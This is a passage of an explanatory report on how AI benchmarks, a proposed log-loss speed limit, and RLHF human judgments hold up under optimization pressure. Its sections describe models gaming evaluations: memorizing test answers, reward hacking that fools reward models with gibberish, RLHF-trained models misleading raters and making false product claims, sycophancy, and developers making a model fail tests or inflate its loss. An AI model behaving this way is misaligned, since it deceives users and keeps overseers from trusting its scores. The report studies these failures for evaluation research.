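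The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough to solve the new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, finding a test in a model's training data doesn't show whether it raised the score, or by how much.

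The ranking was less stable than in the image tests. Many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems, so the leaderboard had overstated their ability. Even the most overfitted models could still do arithmetic, though. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

Writing a new matching version of every test is expensive, so many researchers look for signs of memorization instead. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) removes a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and asks a model to guess its wording. Nothing in the question determines that wording, so a correct guess suggests that the model has seen it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much more often on existing tests than on newly generated ones. So strong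 performance on new arithmetic problems in 2024 doesn't mean that the leading models of 2026 have avoided contamination.

Searching the web for test questions misses much of what models have memorized. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares such searches with behavioral tests of how much six models have memorized of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In science and technology subjects, the behavioral tests found about 38 percentage points more memorization than the searches did. Five of the six models could reproduce questions and answer options almost word for word, and their accuracy depended on the exact wording. Rewording a test helps against this kind of memorization, but detecting more diffuse kinds requires entirely new material. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that none covers every type of contamination,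 and that a clean test may later end up in a new model's training data.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, is a clear recent case of a test losing its value. A model receives a bug report and the project's code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers removed flawed problems from an earlier version, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

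OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the problem. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's ID.

Engineers also audited 138 problems that an older model, o3, had often failed to solve. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), such as tests that require a particular function name that isn't in the bug report. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole set. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%.

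GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem report hadn't asked for, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score on the test had risen in the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, but near the top of this scale, a higher score can be evidence that a model has seen the answers rather than that it programs better.

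*BenchChecker* (October 2026) estimates the effect of contamination on the top ten entries on the public leaderboard. Excluding the problems it identified as contaminated lowered their scores by up to 11.8% of their original value. The drop was below 10% on problems that would take a person less than an hour, but above 20% on those that would take one to four hours. On a related test, Multi-SWE-bench, scores fell by up to 55.9%. These figures don't measure exactly how much contamination helped, because the models might have solved some of the excluded problems anyway.

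Detecting memorization is also harder in programming tests than in multiple-choice ones. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same problem in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorized fix will come out the same every time. But a simple bug may have only one natural fix, so a capable model that hadn't memorized it would repeat it too.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI also wants experts to write more tests privately. Changing how graders compare an answer with a reference might fix tests that reject correct solutions, but it wouldn't remove the answers from a model's training data.

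### One model, two scores

A score can also depend on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). But Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that this result required a special setup. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to figures from the test's organizer, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

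The setup, or harness, is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both versions in its account of an earlier model, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

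ARC Prize also varied the earlier model's reasoning effort. Raising it from medium to maximum increased the model's score on the standard setup from 38.6% to 62.7%, while its score on the adapted setup stayed between 98.4% and 99.9%. A run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 on the adapted setup, compared with $26,000 on the standard one. This suggests that the model could already solve the games, but that the standard setup caused it to repeat much of its reasoning from a few moves earlier.

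The harness can't solve puzzles by itself, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to it. Its two main features don't appear to be specific to these games either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they also tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. A company has an interest in promoting whichever setup suits its models, but the difference between the two scores isn't evidence of gaming. It isn't evidence of contamination either, because a model that had seen the games in training would probably do better on both setups. Evidence of gaming would be an adapter that contained hints about the games, or a gain that disappeared on new games of the same kind.

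The adapted setup shows what the model can do with the memory features its developer provides, and the standard setup shows how it does under the same conditions as every other model. One model's adapted score is therefore not comparable with another's standard score.

### Levels and rankings

A ranking can be correct even when the scores are inflated, as long as the inflation is similar for every model or smaller than the differences between their true accuracies. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 70% and 75%. If contamination adds 10 points to each, both scores are too high but the order is right. If it adds 8 points to the weaker model only, that model scores 78% and incorrectly ranks first.

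On SWE-bench Verified, seven of the top ten entries used models from the same family, and excluding contaminated problems lowered their scores by 8% to 11%. If two entries both started at 80%, drops of 8% and 11% would leave them about 2.4 points apart. The leaderboard can therefore still distinguish strong entries from weak ones, but a lead of a point or two is very weak evidence that one entry is better than another.

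| Test | Does the absolute level survive? | Does the ranking survive? |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, rebuilt in 2019 | No, though harder images are the likely reason | Yes, almost entirely |
| Kaggle contests | Yes, usually within a point or two if the test is large | Broadly, but not among near-equals |
| GSM8k, compared with GSM1k in 2024 | Yes for the leading models, no for several others | Only partly, because some families had inflated scores |
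| SWE-bench Verified in 2026 | No | Only for large differences |
| ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 | Only for a stated setup | Only between models on the same setup |

How much this matters depends on what people use the score for. A developer choosing between two models needs only their ranking. A company that wants to know whether a model can fix its software without supervision needs the absolute score, and so does a regulator setting a limit that no model may cross.

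## Could a limit based on prediction error survive being enforced?

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how low a model's log-loss may go. Twelve days later, Kaplan replied that log-loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for such a limit. Both published loss figures that AI companies usually keep secret.

### Pachocki's case for log-loss

In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The November essay suggests a way to decide when to slow down.

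The proposed limit draws on OpenAI's own records. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the score since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 on, has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. Large advances in computer security and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is a change in perplexity from about 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.1. Pachocki expects more major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

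Pachocki prefers loss to tests of particular skills because models soon get nearly everything right on those tests, whereas OpenAI has used the same measure of loss for years. Loss also doesn't depend on how much of the development work AI does, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for. The proposal would base limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Companies would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring the reasoning that models write out. They would then set the next limit.

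As KIberblick notes, Pachocki concedes that companies measure loss on different data, that a loss figure doesn't show which tasks a model can do, and that written reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering the loss. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either. Going from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the remaining avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only an eighth if it is 0.30.

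### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit also has to work after pretraining, and Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection, including capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number.

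| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal losses on Anthropic's own code but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss usually shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but that a loss figure puts no upper bound on what the model can do. A safety limit needs an upper bound because it has to ensure that permitted models aren't too capable.

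A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which may make some sense because a model with a lower loss may have more potential that later training could bring out. But it would not have stopped o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening its model, according to a Chinese news report of the reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A company could also obey a limit on pretraining and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

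This last objection matters because a limit on loss alone would move optimization pressure from a score that is hard to game toward scores that are easier to game. A model can lower its loss on unseen text only by predicting the text better, but it can often earn a reward without doing what the environment's designers wanted.

### Looking better is hard, looking worse is easy

Log-loss is a strictly proper score, which means a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss only by reporting the true probabilities. If the next word in a program is "return" 70% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61. An overconfident estimate of 0.9 raises the expected loss to 0.76, and an overcautious 0.5 raises it to 0.69.

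As long as companies want a low loss, this property protects the score. It gives no protection once they want a high one. Suppose a model gives the correct token (a word or fragment of a word) a probability of 0.5 in certain places, and its developer alters it so that it gives 0.000001 there instead. The loss in each of those places rises by

ln(0.5 / 0.000001) = ln(500,000) ≈ 13.1

If those places make up 1% of the text, the average loss rises by about 0.13. A model at 0.76 would then score 0.89, most of the way back to GPT-4's level, although 99% of its predictions haven't changed. The developer could choose tokens that hardly matter, such as those in copyright notices, and reverse the change after the test. Ivanov gives a more extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one,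 but it can otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

Other methods are harder to recognize as cheating. A developer could flatten every prediction, lowering a word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, for example. The loss on that word would rise from 0.11 to 0.51, but the word would still be the model's first choice. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, mentions that how a company sets up training or formats the test can also change the result. For example, a company might save its best training data for a later stage and report the loss before that stage.

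Average loss per token also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 200 and the passage has 250 tokens, the average is 0.80. If another company divides the same passage into 320 shorter tokens and predicts it equally well, its average is 0.625. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to a limit on loss per token. A company near such a limit could move away from it by switching to longer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments aren't difficult and that the proposal wasn't yet specific.

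A company near the limit would also lack the usual incentive to train on leaked test text, because memorizing the text lowers the loss. Accidental contamination would make its model reach the limit too early. But the company would still benefit from knowing the text, because it could then make the model worse on exactly that text.

### More capability at the same loss

A company could defeat the purpose of the limit without manipulating its loss figure. The observed relationship between loss and capability arose while companies were free to improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Under a binding limit, they could improve only reinforcement learning, so a model with a loss of 0.70 might be far more capable than a model with the same loss would have been without the limit.

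Ivanov estimated how fast capability was already growing at a fixed loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base version on text newer than any model's training data, and adjusted for differences in tokens. A linear formula based on loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

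According to this formula, a model released a year later with the same loss would score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so capability at fixed loss was growing 52% as fast as the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov calls "far from given", a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

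The estimate describes a period when no limit existed, so it has the weakness that Lucas identified. Companies facing a limit would probably spend more on reinforcement learning, and progress at fixed loss would then be faster than 52%. This is why Ivanov treats a halving as the most the limit could achieve. But progress could also be slower than estimated. Some open-weight models are trained on the outputs of stronger models, and those would improve more slowly if a limit held the stronger models back. Reinforcement learning may also bring diminishing gains if the base model never improves. Nineteen models released over 18 months are too little evidence to tell which effect is larger.

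### Loss sped up, but other measures didn't

How soon a limit would take effect depends on how fast loss is falling. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, their colleague at the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, excluding an internal model from the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

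The change may have an ordinary explanation. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the explanation that others need to improve on. If it is right, some of the recent speed came from catching up and won't last.

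Capability indices show no matching acceleration in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a possible explanation that METR published on December 5. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as those in a long chain of written reasoning. Many capability tests let a model write before it answers, but the loss test does not. A base model could therefore get much better at prediction without an equally sudden improvement in what the finished model achieves by reasoning at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

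The two kinds of measure had already diverged in the opposite direction. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that the best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models drove that acceleration, and Anthropic's had a similar one only in late 2025. Yet *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so anyone tracking only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

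This is stronger evidence against using loss alone than the table's comparison of a few models, because it covers almost three years of releases, although they all come from one company. Loss may still provide the kind of warning Pachocki wants by revealing an increase in potential before capability tests do.

### What is known about the code

The text used to measure the loss is also disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a falling loss on code may partly reflect specialization, which would be the same narrow training that inflates scores on other tests. He also suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI says the amount of held-out data is small. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch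 to a different set of tokens with GPT-4o.

Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring about specialization. Ivanov calculated each loss on code, on ordinary web text and on a miscellaneous mixture, and the choice of text made little difference to the 52% estimate. But Ivanov studied open-weight models and was estimating something other than the slope of OpenAI's curve. OpenAI could test Ord's objection directly by scoring the same 13 models on new prose.

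The code is internal and held out, but it is less clear when it was written or whether people wrote all of it. GPT-3.5's score on the code doesn't establish its age. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives that score as a result on the "current main evaluation dataset", and OpenAI could have run an old model on newer code.

The date helps show whether the code originated outside the models. Engineers who wrote code before 2022 couldn't have had help from GPT-3.5 or its successors. If some of the code is more recent, engineers may have written it with help from earlier OpenAI models, and the company's later models might predict it unusually well. Their loss would then fall partly because the text resembled their own output. Code from a single company also tends to be repetitive, so the training data may contain a file similar to one that was held out.

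### What an imperfect limit could still do

An imperfect limit may be better than none. Ivanov argues that halving the rate of progress would improve on doing nothing, and might even be the right amount to slow it. Davidmanheim is critical of the proposal but thinks a base model's loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its result on a particular dataset.

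A limit on loss partly fixes a weakness in the best-known alternative, a limit on computing power. Companies keep learning to train better models with the same amount of computing. Faisal reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A computing limit at that level wouldn't have stopped them, but a limit on loss covers improvements from better methods as well as from more computing.

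In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman nonetheless prefers limits on computing, or a required delay before companies use new models. One reason is that a company can obey a limit on the models it creates while its researchers keep finding better ways to train them. Lorica (2026) reports the same concern from Anthropic in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. When the companies lifted the limit, or someone stole the methods and ignored it, the next model could be far better than the last. Davidmanheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is "fundamentally insufficient" and would first stop all training until companies have agreed on rules.

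Combining several measures would close some of the gaps. If companies had to stop at a loss of 0.88 or a capability score of 145, whichever came first, the loss limit would stop GPT-4.5 and the capability limit would stop o3. Kaplan suggests tracking general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how well people oversee AI agents and on how the company divides its computing power.

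A capability limit also gives developers a reason to make a model look less capable, which they can do by training it to fail tests. This is harder to hide once a model is on sale, because customers can see what it does and competitors can test it. For an unreleased model, outsiders depend on the company's report unless someone independent has access. Kaplan and Anthropic both propose placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

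Evaluators with access to the model could detect the simpler ways of raising the loss. If a few tokens account for most of the increase, a list of each token's loss would show it. If the developer has flattened every prediction, the evaluator can sharpen them again and see whether the loss falls. If the developer has made the model worse on one text, it will do noticeably better on a comparable text that the evaluator chooses at the last minute. An evaluator who receives only the average loss from the developer can't run any of these checks.

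## Do human judgments stay valid when models are trained to win them?

People who judge a model's answers can hurry, tire or be persuaded, unlike a fixed text. Developers still depend on them to judge qualities that have no answer key, such as clarity and tact. Developers usually train the model against a reward model that predicts human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

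### The raters and the copy of the raters

RLHF aims at the reward model directly and at the raters only through it. The discrepancy therefore has two parts:

reward − goal = (reward − human rating) + (human rating − goal)

Suppose an essay deserves 60, a teacher would give it 70, and a program that predicts teachers' grades gives it 95. The program overestimates the teacher's grade by 25 points, and the teacher's grade is itself 10 points too high. A teacher who reads the essay will catch the program's error but not their own.

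Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, made a reward model's error as large as they could by training a language model to attack it, using only the scores it returned. In one version, a fixed scrambling step replaced almost every token the attacking model wrote with another token chosen at random. The reward model therefore received nonsense, and training reinforced whatever nonsense scored well.

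The target had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average reward of 17.5. After training, the scrambled text averaged 43.8, and all 800 samples scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while a jumble of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages scored 43.75.

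The reward model usually gives nonsense low scores. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5, and the scrambled text averaged about −18 before training. The search found rare patterns that score highly, some of them very fragile. Text from a second scrambling method scored above 30 at its full length of 2,048 tokens, but about 7 when Zhang and colleagues cut it to 1,792.

Ordinary RLHF is much less likely to produce text like this, because it usually penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, and Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off. They didn't ask people to rate the text, but the printed samples obviously aren't answers. A developer who reads a few outputs will catch this failure, however high the reward.

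### When people accept wrong answers

Reading the outputs doesn't help if the reader misjudges them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common. One small model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

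For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct judgments. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, written by the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each answer.

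Wen and colleagues knew which answers were right because several people with no time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and a program had to pass an average of 34 tests to count as correct. The rewards used in training were cruder. For the reading model, they came from either a general reward model built from public votes on chatbots or one built from judgments of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that raters tend to write.

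| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. A developer who sees only approval can't tell whether a model has become more accurate or more persuasive. Suppose raters accept 90% of right answers, and half of a model's answers are right. If raters accept 47% of its wrong answers, its approval rate is 68.5%. If it becomes more persuasive and they accept 70% of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 80%. To reach 80% without becoming more persuasive, it would have to get about 77% of answers right.

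The raters judging programs put slightly more effort into the trained model's work, spending longer on it (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's code was tangled and hard to read, so they relied on their tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one's was more convincing and it contradicted itself less.

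### A disputed experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues trained the reading model. The training software cut each passage so short that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. The reading model could therefore learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

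They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their check contradicts this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the base model or the prompt must have mattered too.

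Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design because real raters often can't check everything, though their paper hadn't mentioned this. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and used no human raters, so the measurements in the table still stand, and people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But it is now doubtful that standard RLHF would have produced those models. The experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, in which neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth.

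In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant in a simulated shop and controlled what information it had about a feature the shopper wanted. When its information showed that a product lacked the feature, the assistant still claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% after, an increase that lack of information can't explain. When it had no information either way, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

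Satisfaction rose as well, with more than 80% of responses earning the top rating after training. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it. The harm from true but misleading statements, measured by the quality of the shoppers' decisions, nearly doubled.

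The models were small, another language model classified their claims, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction, whereas commercial developers combine many rewards. But the experiment shows that a model with access to the truth can still learn to say something else if it is rewarded before the customer finds out.

### How pressure amplifies agreement

A rater can also reward agreement without checking anything. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training increases it.

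Let β be the optimization pressure. If training works perfectly and includes the usual penalty for leaving the base model, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

When a prompt contains a false belief, each possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Training increases agreement exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones.

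Suppose the base model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, and every correction earns 0. With β = 1, agreeing answers have a weight of 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82 and corrections have a weight of 0.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. That rises to 76% with β = 2 and 90% with β = 3. A base model that agreed only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time at β = 1, because training would have little agreement to amplify.

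Comparing average rewards isn't always enough to predict whether training will increase agreement. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth earns 5. Corrections earn twice as much on average, and light optimization pressure (β = 0.1) reduces agreement from 30% to 29%. But at β = 1, the rare high-scoring answers dominate and agreement rises to 71%. A developer who tested only light pressure would conclude that training made the model more honest.

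Shapira and colleagues trace the rewards back to the raters. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that they prefer it. If this formula describes the raters correctly, agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections exactly when the log-odds, averaged across all pairs, favor agreement. Under light optimization pressure, this average determines whether training makes the model agree more often.

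Averaging the log-odds of raters' preferences can favor a different answer than counting which one wins more often. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds for the agreeing answer are about 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, for an average of about −0.09. The one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, so the corrections score higher on average.

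Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing wrong beliefs and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received higher rewards on average. Stronger optimization, which meant choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of a model's answers, increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

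The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at 30% under any amount of optimization pressure. But this requires a program that detects such agreement, and the model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research that found people prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness, but they didn't measure the raters' bias themselves. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question judges the answer, since that person may share the answer's mistake.

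### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect users' judgments of its responses. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the buttons. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from this case how much the buttons contributed.

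OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial of the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns.

But the trial measured thumbs-up ratings and preferences, which resembled what the training had rewarded, so approval there was weak evidence of anything else. The testers' unease was vague, but nobody had trained the model on it, so unlike the trial results, it was independent of the update's training signal.

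*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives one reason such changes can be abrupt. If a frank answer gets a reward of 1.00 and a flattering one gets 0.99, a model that always picks the answer with the highest reward will always be frank. Adding 0.02 to the flattering answer's reward will make the model always flatter. Xu proves that rewarding a model for keeping some randomness in its choices makes the shift gradual, though it somewhat lowers the reward the model gets for its answers. If β is 10 in the formula above and the base model gives both answers equal probability, the same change raises flattery only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

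### How firm the judgments were at the start

Human ratings may be unreliable even before anyone trains on them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people online to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain why. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 people missed all four. One participant praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

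This doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are arbitrary, because participants had to recall the two answers from memory and might have made the same choice if they had seen the pair again. Normal data collection also doesn't involve swapping people's choices. A more direct sign of instability is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

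Wu also trained reward models on data with some preferences deliberately reversed. Reversing about a sixth of the preferences halved the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in the smaller model, and reversing about a third did so in the larger one. Yet accuracy, the usual check, hardly changed, falling by less than one percentage point with 10% reversed.

When Wu reversed half the preferences, the labels contained no information. Wu used a reward model trained on those labels to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The chosen answers scored no better on a reward model trained on the original labels, even though their scores from the corrupted model kept rising.

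Random inconsistency is still an easier problem than shared bias, because it averages out. If each teacher's grade is off by 20 points at random, the average of 100 teachers' grades is typically off by 2. But if every teacher overrates flattery by 5 points, the average of a million teachers' grades still overrates it by 5, and training can exploit the full amount.

### Voting leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into scores, scaled so that a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so a model can't simply memorize an answer key.

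A company can still choose what to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

How much this helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, which can't both be right. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated numbers are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, reports that submitting 50 identical models made a negligible difference in a more faithful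 simulation.

Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so luck easily explains the gap. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. With 16 times as many votes for each copy, the excess would shrink to about 5 points. The operators are therefore right that luck matters little once a model has enough votes.

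But companies submit different versions of a model, not identical copies. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that luck is less likely to explain. A company that picks the higher-scoring version may well keep its advantage when new people vote, because voters prefer that version. More votes would confirm the score without showing that the model was better at anything other than winning votes.

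LMArena also said that it publishes scores only for released models. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that a company could still test dozens of versions, release the winner and hide the other scores. In a related case, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. LMArena added the publicly available version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules.

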